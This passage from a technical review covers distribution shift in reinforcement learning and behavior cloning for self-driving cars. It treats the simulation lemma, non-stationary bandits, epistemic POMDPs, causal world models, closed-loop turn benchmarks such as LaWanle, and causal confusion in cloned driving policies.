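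The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. On new inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two rules disagree. The rules disagree on new inputs at a rate at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than on old inputs. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if $h$ errs on 2 percent of old inputs, $h^*$ errs on 1 percent of inputs in each domain, and $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 10 percentage points, then $h$ errs on at most 14 percent of new inputs.

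Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell camera frames from the new city apart from the old frames. If even a good classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes of rules, so in practice the estimate is approximate.

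Estimating $\lambda$ does require labels from the new domain, and posterior drift can raise $\lambda$ even when $d$ is zero. On the road with the unseen speed limit, old and new inputs look identical, so $d$ is zero. If the right answer has changed for 60 percent of inputs, every rule is wrong on each of those inputs either before or after the change, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.6. More data from the old road does not reduce it. But if the cameras can read the new sign, the same legal change alters the input, and the rule "obey the sign" is right both before and after. Whether a change in the world counts as covariate shift or posterior drift therefore depends partly on what the model observes.

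A few labeled examples from the new domain also help. Suppose training gives weight $\alpha$ to errors on new examples and $1-\alpha$ to errors on old ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that this weighted error differs from the error in the new domain by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d+\lambda)$. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the harm from outdated data but makes the model depend more on a small sample. In their tests on sentiment classification, a suitable intermediate weight beat training on only old data, on only new data, and on all examples weighted equally.

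When a driving policy is moved to a new city, its inputs change both because the city is different and because the policy's own errors lead the car to different positions (policy-induced shift). Frames that a human driver collected in the new city would show its streets but not those positions, so a divergence estimated from them could be too low.

### What a frozen policy loses

RL theory measures a change in the environment by its effect on total reward. The basic result is the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 for a learner that plans with an imperfect model of its environment, but it compares any two environments with the same states and actions, such as last year's road and this year's. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states it for a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1 per step.

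Let $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ be the policy's expected discounted reward from the same starting state in each environment. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest change in the expected reward of any state. For the dynamics, take a state, add up the absolute changes in the probability of each possible next state, and let $\epsilon_P$ be the largest such total. Then

$$|V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

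The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. A changed reward function slightly reduces the reward on each of those steps. A changed transition can put the car in a bad state and reduce the reward on every later step, which is why the effective horizon appears squared. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore notes that errors in the dynamics are much more serious than errors in the reward.

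Suppose a policy earns 1 per step on the road and 0 off it, and never leaves the road under the original conditions. Ice then adds a 0.001 chance per step of sliding off for good. This moves probability 0.001 from staying on the road to leaving it, so $\epsilon_P$ is 0.002.

| Effective horizon (also the reward on the old road) | Simulation lemma's limit on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9.9 | 9.0 |
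| 1,000 steps | 999 | 500 |

The calculation resembles the one for the cloned policy that steers off the road with the same probability, except that here the policy makes no mistakes and ice causes the car to leave the road.

The lemma overstates the loss at the longer horizon because it counts some of the probability twice. A car that has already left the road cannot leave it again. Lobel and Parr track how much of the two environments' state distributions still overlaps after each step, and obtain a smaller limit. With unchanged rewards it is

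$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}$$

No general bound can be lower than this limit, because the loss in the icy road example equals it exactly. The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon when the change is small, then levels off for larger changes because a policy can't lose more than the total reward available.

Lobel and Parr also compare the old policy with the best policy for the new environment. If the old policy was optimal before the change, it falls short of the new optimum by at most twice the limit above. The same argument works for a clone if we add its shortfall in the old environment. A clone and an RL policy that scored equally well before the change therefore have the same guarantee after it.

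The guarantee is often pessimistic because $\epsilon_P$ is the largest change anywhere in the environment. For example, a landslide on a road that the policy never takes makes $\epsilon_P$ large but doesn't affect the policy's performance. The survey also gives a version that averages the error over the states in the collected data, but this version needs an extra term for how much the policy's behavior differs from the behavior that produced the data.

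### Two roads to work

These bounds limit how much performance a policy can lose when the environment changes, but a policy can also respond to the change. Suppose a car commutes every morning by road A, which takes 20 minutes, or road B, which takes 30. Roadworks then increase the travel time on road A to 45 minutes.

A policy that observes current travel times can switch to B on the first morning, even with frozen parameters, if its training covered days when B was faster. A clone can learn this from a driver who checked the times and took the faster road, and an RL policy can learn it in a simulator that varies the times. But if A was faster on every recorded or simulated day, the rule "take A" fits the training data as well as "take the faster road" does. Either method may then produce a policy that ignores the travel times, much as clones can learn wrong cues from driving logs.

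A frozen policy that does not observe the times keeps taking A and loses 15 minutes on every trip, however it was trained.

A learner that is not given the travel times in advance can keep an estimate for each road and, after every trip, correct the estimate for the road it took by a tenth of the error. After $n$ slow trips, its estimate for A is $45 - 25(0.9)^n$ minutes. This is 28.6 after four trips and 30.2 after five, so it takes B on the sixth morning. The delay in switching has added 75 minutes of travel in total.

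The same learner can fail to notice that a road has become faster. Suppose A still takes 20 minutes and a new bypass cuts B from 30 minutes to 10. If the learner always takes the road with the lower estimate, it stays on A, where every trip takes the expected 20 minutes. It never drives on B, so its estimate for B stays at 30 and it loses 10 minutes a day indefinitely.

Random exploration fixes this slowly. If the learner picks a road at random on 5 percent of trips, it tries B about once in 40 trips. Its estimate for B after $n$ tries is $10 + 20(0.9)^n$, which first drops below 20 on the seventh try, after about 280 trips. By then it has lost about 45 hours compared with a driver who knew about the bypass. Before the bypass opened, exploration also added about 15 seconds to the average trip.

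| Decision-maker | A rises from 20 to 45 minutes | B falls from 30 to 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, sees current times, trained on days when either road was faster | Switches at once | Switches at once |
| Frozen, does not see current times | Never switches | Never switches |
| Keeps learning, always takes the better-looking road | Switches after 5 bad trips | Never switches |
| Keeps learning, picks at random on 5 percent of trips | Switches after about 5 bad trips | Switches after about 280 trips |

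A better learner could improve on this, but only to a limited extent. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) studies *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. In one family of these problems, an established option starts out better than every challenger by some amount $g$, but one challenger may suddenly become better than it by $g$. The two roads are an example, with a $g$ of 10 minutes. Zhang's rewards have no random noise, so trying the improved challenger once reveals the change.

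Trying B on 1 percent of 10,000 trips wastes 1,000 minutes if the bypass never opens. If it does open, the learner detects this after 100 trips on average, which wastes about another 1,000 minutes. Trying B on only 0.1 percent of trips cuts the first loss to 100 minutes but raises the second to about 10,000. Zhang proves that no learner can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor, even if it is given the exact kind of change in advance.

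The trade-off disappears if the car receives current times for both roads, because it can then learn about B without driving there. In this case, having that information helps the car more than being able to keep learning.

### Learning while the world keeps changing

Theorists score learners in a changing environment by their *dynamic regret*, which is how much less reward they earn than a learner that always uses the best policy for current conditions. When A slows down, the learner that switches after five trips has a dynamic regret of 75 minutes, while the frozen policy's regret grows by 15 minutes a day.

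Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, extend this idea from bandits to problems in which actions also affect later states. If $\rho_t^*$ is the best long-run average reward in the environment of step $t$, dynamic regret over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\rho_t^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t,a_t)]\Big)$$

No learner can keep up with an environment that changes arbitrarily, so the theory assumes a limit on the total change. Cheung and colleagues use two *variation budgets*. $B_r$ is the largest change in any expected reward between consecutive steps, summed over all steps, and $B_p$ is the corresponding sum for transition probabilities. Later work, such as *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses similar budgets.

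Their algorithm estimates the environment from only the most recent observations, because older ones describe conditions that may no longer hold. Shortening this window of observations excludes more outdated data but leaves fewer observations to average. The algorithm then plans for the most favorable environment consistent with its estimates, which leads it to try options for which it has little data.

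This approach works for bandits but can fail when actions affect later states. Observations in one window come from different moments, and combining them can suggest an environment in which some states take about as many steps to reach as the window is long, although every real environment allowed quick travel between them. Cheung and colleagues avoid this by deliberately widening the range of environments that the algorithm considers possible. Their bound on dynamic regret is then proportional to

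$$(B_r+B_p)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

if we leave out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. For a given amount of change, the average loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer, but halving it takes 16 times as many steps. A second algorithm, which tunes the first one as it runs, achieves the same rate without knowing the budgets. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) applies the same tuning method to actor-critic learning, which trains a policy together with an estimate of its future reward.

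*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) improves the rate with MASTER, a method that runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm on different timescales. Short-lived copies detect large changes quickly, and longer-lived ones detect small changes. MASTER restarts learning when it detects a change. In bandits and in tasks made up of separate episodes, its dynamic regret is at most about the smaller of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $L$ is the number of periods between changes and $\Delta$ is the total amount of change. No method can achieve a better rate, even if it knows $L$ and $\Delta$ beforehand.

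The rate leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which are enormous for MASTER. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests for change cannot trigger in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a choice between two options, the minimum is 143 billion, far more choices than any commuter makes. Up to about 400 trillion rounds, the guaranteed limit on regret is larger than the regret of a learner that earns nothing. In simulated bandit problems with occasional abrupt changes, methods built on standard statistical tests for change consistently did better than MASTER.

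Steady drift is harder to handle than occasional change. If traffic shifts by at least a fixed amount every day, the total change grows in proportion to time. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that the best possible dynamic regret then grows in proportion to time as well, so even the ideal learner keeps losing a constant amount per trip.

Cheung and colleagues also assume that the learner can always get from any state to any other in a limited time. This fits driving badly because a wrecked car cannot return to the road. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a learner that explores by taking real risks in traffic.

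Keeping a solution up to date also takes computation. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) proved that after a change to just two transition probabilities for one action in one state, updating the estimate of the best achievable reward could take time nearly proportional to the size of the whole problem, so learning afresh might be preferable. But the proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems, which is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes a weaker hypothesis that the conjecture implies, and OpenAI announced a refutation at about the same time.

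The theorem therefore no longer shows that such updates must be slow, but nobody has made them fast. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Papadimitriou and Peng's result on new actions does not depend on the hypothesis. It shows that an algorithm can account for a new option, such as a new road, much faster, in time that depends on the horizon and the required accuracy.

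### New environments as hidden information

The learners in these theorems have many trips to adapt, while a frozen policy in a new town may have only one drive. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard RL prepares a policy badly for that one drive, even if the new town comes from the same distribution as the training towns.

One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With practice, it learns to read every training map perfectly. RL therefore trains it to use the map, which earns the higher reward in training. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the handwriting, and if it does so more than 5 percent of the time, looking through the windows would have been better. So the best choice in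 new zoos can be one that was worse in every training zoo.

The robot has not learned how to read this particular map, which has the same effect as hiding part of the state, even though the map contains all the information the robot needs. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this idea by considering every environment consistent with the training experience. Each test run takes place in one of these environments, but the policy does not observe which one. They call this problem an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process). If the assumed probabilities of the environments are right, a policy's average score in this problem equals its expected score in the new environment.

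When some information is hidden, the best policy generally needs memory, because past events give clues about which environment it is in. Without memory, the best policy may have to act partly at random. Ghosh and colleagues showed this with a game in which a program names the piece of clothing in a picture, loses a point for each wrong answer, and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard RL method learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when its first answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer indefinitely.

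Suppose a program must guess what a picture shows until it is right, and the picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. A program that always says "shirt" never finds the right answer when the picture is a coat, which happens one time in five. A program that remembers its guesses says "shirt" first and "coat" if that is wrong, and makes 0.2 mistakes on average. The best program without memory chooses each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. It says "shirt" two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 mistakes on average.

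Solving larger problems exactly is infeasible, so Ghosh and colleagues tested an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, penalizes each for departing from a combined policy, and uses the combined policy at test time. When the four policies disagree, the combined policy can still choose among several actions. Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on four video games with 200 training levels each. LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than the score of the random policy it started from.

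This is strong evidence that reacting to the current state is not enough for an RL policy to adapt to new situations. However, the new levels came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the experiments measured only the effect of training on too few environments. A real change in the environment adds to the difficulty, and it may produce an environment that was assumed to have zero probability.

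Ghosh and colleagues are right that an ordinary classifier can safely give its most likely answer, because it gets only one attempt. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cloned policy, which is also trained by supervised learning but acts repeatedly. If it copies an expert who always reads the map correctly, its training recordings never show what to do after a wrong turn. The problem comes from making a series of decisions under uncertainty, so it affects cloned driving policies too.

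A frozen policy with memory can respond to changes on the two roads. Engineers could train it on long series of simulated commutes in which travel times change without warning. The policy could then take A, find that the trip took 45 minutes, and take B the next day with its parameters still fixed. Because its reward would cover the whole series, training could also teach it to try B occasionally. This works only for the kinds of change that the simulator includes.

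### Robustness and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any decision-maker that does well under a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a *causal model* of its environment. Such a model describes which variables influence which others, and so predicts what happens when something outside the system alters one of them. For example, rain slows traffic and makes drivers turn on their wipers. In recorded data, wiper use is correlated with slow traffic, but a causal model correctly predicts that turning the wipers off will not speed up traffic.

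The proof reconstructs the model from the decisions. Suppose the car does not see current travel times, A normally takes 20 minutes and B takes 30, and accidents on A cause a delay of unknown length. Someone tells the car how likely an accident is today. The car should take A when the probability is low and switch to B once it is high enough. If a perfect decision-maker switches at 25 percent, a quarter of the delay must equal the 10-minute difference between the roads, so we can infer from the switching point that an accident adds 40 minutes.

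Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all problems of the type they consider, enough of these switching points determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the outcome, including those the decision-maker cannot observe. If the decision-maker's choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a good enough causal model is sufficient to work out good decisions after any such change.

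The theorem assumes that a policy makes good decisions under changes to every relevant variable, including arbitrary mixtures of changes. A policy that handles only ordinary traffic jams needs much less causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes would still imply some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

The theorem also covers only problems in which the best policy depends on how likely different conditions are. If a display shows the car accurate current travel times for both roads, taking the faster one is best whatever causes the delays, so the theorem does not apply and the policy does not need causal knowledge. If the display breaks, the car has to infer the travel times from the weather or the hour, and causal knowledge becomes useful again.

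The proofs also assume that the decision does not affect the environment. This is nearly true when one commuter picks a road, but false for steering and braking, which determine the next state. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

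The result assumes that the decision-maker knows which change has occurred, as when someone tells the car today's accident risk. This assumption makes the result stronger, because coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard, so any knowledge needed when the change is announced is also needed when it isn't.

None of this gives RL an automatic advantage. The theorem concerns what a robust policy must have learned, however it was trained, and does not guarantee that training on rewards will produce that knowledge. Richens and Everitt point out that training cannot produce a causal model if the training data don't contain enough information to identify one. If accidents on A happened only on rainy days, one could not tell from a driving log, or from a simulator that reproduces the same pattern, how much of the delay was due to the rain. A simulator that varies rain and accidents separately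 would supply the missing information, both to an RL policy trained in it and to a policy cloned from an expert who drives in it.

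## Simulator experiments: cloned driving policies beyond the recorded drive

A simulator can keep a street as it was on the day of the recording while a policy drives off the recorded path, so it is well suited to detecting policy-induced shift. The newest simulators rebuild real streets from camera recordings. Gao and colleagues used three of them to build LaWanle, a benchmark for one basic maneuver, a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. Policies that planned about nine in ten turns correctly from recorded frames failed most turns when they drove them in simulation.

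### One maneuver in three simulators

LaWanle contains 269 turns that human drivers made in the original recordings: 57 from the simulator AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. Scoring runs from 20 meters before the junction to 5 meters past it. A policy fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, stalls, does not take the turn or never reaches the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking does not count as a failure. On HUGSIM, a policy drives every turn from eight starts. One is 40 meters before the junction and another is 25 meters before it. The other six each differ from the 25-meter start by half a meter to one side, 3 degrees of heading or 1 m/s of speed.

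Gao and colleagues ran six published models of different designs, four of which also have scores on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark of logged frames. On the 2,406 NAVSIM frames where the human driver was turning, those four models' plans succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time, under a stricter rule that also counted red lights. In closed loop, the six models passed 36 percent of turns on average, and the best result for any model on any simulator was 68 percent.

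The table gives the percentage of turns passed. It also includes a replay of the original human drives and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose lane-keeping model Gao and colleagues trained to make turns.

| Policy | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
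| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| openpilot, as released | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| openpilot, after further training | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

All six published models learned from recorded driving, though not all by cloning alone. AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models also had reinforcement fine-tuning, but the rewards scored plans that the models made from logged states. This fine-tuning therefore gave them no practice in states they reached themselves.

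Turning was easy in the NAVSIM frames. In about half of them the car was already turning, and nearly every plan continued the turn. At the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within the four seconds NAVSIM simulates, so its ordinary NAVSIM score is almost as high as a turning plan's.

Earlier open-loop tests had a cruder flaw. They measured a plan's distance from the human's path, so a dangerous plan could score better than a safe one. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the autonomous driving research group KE:SAI, gives an example in which the human drove at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h is 18.75 meters off on average, while one that keeps the human's speed but swerves off the road is only 0.90 meters off. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that models trained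 on nuScenes, a dataset of fairly simple scenes used in many such tests, made too little use of what their cameras showed.

A single closed-loop score can also hide the problem. WA-JEPA passes 68 percent of the turns in HUGSIM and garage passes 51 percent, but both score 0.46 because most of the score depends on how the car reacts to vehicles that the simulator inserts.

### Small heading errors inside the junction

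The clearest sign of policy-induced shift is that the model garage planned to leave the human driver's path more often when it started from positions it had driven to itself. Inside AlpaSim junctions, the point two seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a one-meter corridor around the human's path in 12 percent of frames when garage planned from those positions, compared with 2 to 3 percent when it planned from the human's recorded positions.

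Drift does less harm on straight road. On Odyssey, the policies garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR completed 87 to 91 percent of straight stretches about as long as a turn, but only 33 to 41 percent of turns. Traffic did not explain the difference, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine of ten failed turns.

Gao and colleagues used HUGSIM's varied starts to find where failures on turns begin. Each model passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41 percent of the turns, except AutoVLA, which did so on 69 percent. The cars had largely corrected their initial differences in heading and speed by 10 meters before the junction, so their approach gave little indication of which would fail, and they diverged only inside the junction. Five meters past the entry, the failing car was further from the human's heading than the passing car in 82 percent of the pairs.

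The failing cars had not strayed far from familiar positions either. At the first bad plan of a failed turn, the median distance from the human's path was between 0.23 and 0.52 meters, depending on the simulator. On successful turns, the median was more than 0.8 meters.

To test whether heading errors cause failures, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry on turns that a model passed without the rotation. With the rotation, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, the retrained openpilot model failed 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. The first two models failed when the car pointed toward the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA failed when it pointed toward the outside. Rotating the car the other way caused no failures, and moving it 5 centimeters sideways caused 1 failure in 176 runs.

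They also tried the reverse on 71 failed turns, rotating each plan by the car's current heading error before the simulator carried it out. The typical correction was only one or two degrees, yet the car completed 36 of the turns without incident. With corrections of the same size in a random direction, it completed 3. The heading-error corrections relied on the human's path, which no policy has on the road, so they can help explain the failures but can't prevent them in real driving. They also leave about half of the failures unexplained, and the experiments do not show what in the networks makes their own corrections too small.

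A human driver could easily recover from a heading error of 4 degrees, and in theory expert labels on the policy's own states help most when such recovery is easy.

### Training on the policy's own turns

Gao and colleagues tested this with the openpilot model, which its developers did not design for turns at junctions. They froze the part of the network that processes images and trained the remaining 5 percent of the parameters in two stages. The first stage used driving logs, including some views shifted slightly off the recorded path, with the human's path as the label. This raised the pass rate on AlpaSim from 19 to 51 percent. In the second stage, which followed DAgger, the policy drove in separate AlpaSim scenes, and a program with access to the map labeled each state with a path back to the lane. The pass rate rose to 76 percent. It also rose on Odyssey and HUGSIM, where the policy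 had no closed-loop training.

The rise from 51 to 76 percent overstates the effect of the on-policy labels, because the second stage also trained for longer and included samples that penalized plans for leaving the road or coming too close to other road users. Removing only the labels on the policy's own states lowered the pass rate by between 9 and 15 points on each simulator. This is still a substantial benefit, and it required an expert's labels rather than a driving reward.

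Training on recovery data, which are similar to the disturbed demonstrations that Zhang and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds, gave a less encouraging result. The researchers pushed the car off its line at junctions, labeled the way back, and trained the policy further on a mixture of these data and its earlier data. The new policy completed 23 of 27 turns with an artificial push, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long on the old data. But it was no better than the control at turns without a push, and it passed 17 points fewer on HUGSIM.

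The policy had learned to correct itself by following the navigation route. Shifting the route 1.75 meters sideways moved the policy's plan by 38 percent of that distance, about twice as far as it moved the control's. Following the route worked in training, where the route was accurate, but Odyssey's route often lies outside the lane at corners. Before the recovery training, the policy had driven 12 Odyssey turns cleanly. After the training, it completed 2 of them with Odyssey's route and 11 with an accurate one.

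Training with randomly displaced routes reduced this dependence and at first seemed to add 8 or 9 points on Odyssey. The researchers then trained the control for the same number of extra steps without new data, and this alone produced most of the gain. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run. The recovery data was also added to DAgger data, so disturbed demonstrations might still help a policy trained only on clean driving.

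All versions passed far fewer turns than the human replay, which passed between 88 and 100 percent. But the replay is an imperfect reference. AlpaSim's scenes come from the same drives, so the perfect score there means little. On HUGSIM the replay fails because it collides with inserted vehicles that it cannot react to, and on Odyssey because a corner of the car leaves the mapped road area by less than 0.8 meters. A person driving in the simulators would probably do better on HUGSIM and Odyssey, and Gao and colleagues plan to test this.

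### Copying the wrong cue

The policy that followed a misplaced route had learned to depend on a cue that was reliable in training but not in use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a general form of this problem, called *causal confusion*, in which a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

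In their example, a camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions almost perfectly. When the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the rule never makes the car start braking. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered would have less information but would drive better, because it would have to use the road.

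The previous action is a common cue of this kind. If a driver brakes for 3 seconds in every 30 and a recorder stores ten frames a second, the rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong in only 2 of every 300 frames, when braking starts and when it stops. The rule would match 99.3 percent of held-out frames, but a car that started without braking and followed it would never brake.

de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks. In Atari games they printed it on the screen as a small number. Policies that received this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong they predicted held-out expert actions better than the other policies but scored lower when they played.

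They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on recordings than one that did not. But it covered little more than half the distance and collided about twice as often, although collision counts varied widely between runs.

Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that reflected the true causes. They searched for that subset either by running the candidate policies and comparing their rewards, or by asking the expert about states where the candidates disagreed. Both methods require information beyond the original recordings, because the true cause and the misleading cue occur together in those recordings.

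Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of causal confusion in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car waiting at a red light is stationary for many frames, so zero speed is strongly correlated with not accelerating in the recordings. The cloned policy learned this association and sometimes failed to set off again after stopping, which the researchers called the *inertia problem*.

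When policies were trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of test drives that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data. Training on 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image was a partial remedy, as it encouraged the network to use visual cues. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

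In the closely related *copycat problem*, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposed a remedy that uses only recorded data. Because the misleading cue is known to be the previous action, the training method can target it directly, without searching through all possible causes.

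Current models have similar problems. At T-junctions in LaWanle, WA-JEPA plans almost the same path whether its navigation command is "left" or "right", and the ends of the two paths differ by less than a degree. In its training data, 78 percent of turns were already visible in the car's recent motion, so the model could usually predict the driver's path without the command. DrivoR uses its command mainly at low speed, because the human drivers in its training data slowed down before they turned. When Gao and colleagues gave it a false speed reading of 2 m/s on 110 turns it had missed, it started 63 of them and completed 33.

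Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *DriveMLP* that Diffusion Planner, a recent cloned planner, lost nearly 10 points in closed loop when it received more information about the car's own motion. The same kind of information improved their policy, which had trained in closed loop. One likely reason is that a policy cannot keep relying on a misleading cue if its training score depends on what happens after it acts.

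Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that researchers disagree on whether to call these failures causal confusion or a form of distribution shift, and regard the problem as unsolved under either name. Most known cases have needed their own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Guo, Dong and colleagues trained a small network to correct a robot's actions using a human operator's interventions. It worked only when they stopped giving it the robot's original action as an input.

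### The KE:SAI recipe

The garage model comes from KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which gives the full recipe for a driving policy trained only by imitation. The recipe deals with two inputs that the policy is likely to use as shortcuts. The first is the car's current speed, which usually predicts its future speed well, so a policy that relies on it may brake too late when the car ahead slows. The second is a set of up to three *target points*, 40, 60 and 80 meters ahead on the intended route, which a policy may follow even when they lie off the road.

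In the first stage of training, the network learns to recognize the road and other objects from camera images, without the car's speed or target points. The second stage adds the speed and trains the network to plan a path. The third adds the three target points but drops each one with a probability of 91 percent. All three points are therefore missing in about 75 percent of training examples ($0.91^3 \approx 0.75$), and the policy has to drive from the images. With the same amount of computation, this order worked better in KE:SAI's experiments than giving the planner target points from the beginning.

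The recipe also changes how the planner handles forks. A policy trained to minimize its average error may steer between two exits if some human drivers took each one. A diffusion planner learns a distribution of possible paths and samples one, so it can choose one exit.

The results are good evidence for imitation. Training garage used about 1,800 hours of public driving data and took less than a day on one server with eight processors. It needed no reward function or practice in a simulator. With the same parameters on six benchmarks, garage performed about as well as the best published policies trained under similar restrictions. It also scored higher on AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA trained on 80,000 hours of driving. Gao and colleagues reproduced garage's AlpaSim score and found that its turn pass rate varied less between simulators than any other model's.

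The target points remain important despite the dropout. Gao and colleagues tested the second-stage version, which has no target points, and its pass rate on turns was 7 percentage points lower on AlpaSim, 19 lower on Odyssey and 29 lower on HUGSIM, mostly because it took the wrong exit. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023) had already shown that target points can help a policy recover from steering errors. This shortcut therefore helps or harms depending on how accurate the route is. Garage still stalled on 12 to 17 percent of turns, which resembles the inertia problem, although the tests do not establish the cause.

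### Hours of driving and range of situations

Extra hours of similar driving can make a clone worse, so another approach is to choose the demonstrations more carefully. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) wrote a program that found the turns available at the next junction from every starting point in two simulated towns. It then had CARLA's autopilot drive from each point, with small random changes to the starting position, and kept only drives that included one of the turns still needed.

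The training data consisted of 448 recordings of about 30 seconds each, or 3.3 hours in total. A small policy cloned from them drove for hours without a collision, including on new routes, and also drove in a town it had not seen. It took 20 actions a second, or 72,000 an hour. A clone's errors therefore need not build up over a long drive if it can correct them as they occur.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The car was alone on the road, and Kieto watched the drives but did not log them as a benchmark. The simulator's map also gave the policy the exact position of the lane center relative to the car. A drifting car needs this information, so the map data may explain much of the success. The study also did not compare policies trained on narrow and broad demonstrations under the same conditions. Even after careful selection, 89 percent of the training examples showed straight driving,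 because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the road before and after it.

Coverage also depends on whether the policy can see what the expert was reacting to. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LEAD* using CARLA, where the expert is usually a program with access to the simulator's full state. The expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, which teaches the policy to brake for no visible reason. It also knows other cars' exact speeds, so it can safely leave gaps that would be dangerous for a policy that has to estimate those speeds from sensors. Even unlimited demonstrations from such an expert would not remove this mismatch. The researchers limited the expert to what the car's sensors could detect and gave the policy better information about the intended route, which together produced leading closed-loop results.

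### From reconstructed streets to real roads

Reconstructed streets are more realistic than CARLA's towns, and researchers can repeat the same turn in them with one detail changed. Image quality does not appear to explain the failed turns. Gao and colleagues compared garage's plans on real and rendered images from the same recorded positions, and only 4 or 5 of 182 plans were wrong with either kind of image. They could not compare the two away from the recorded path, because no real images exist there.

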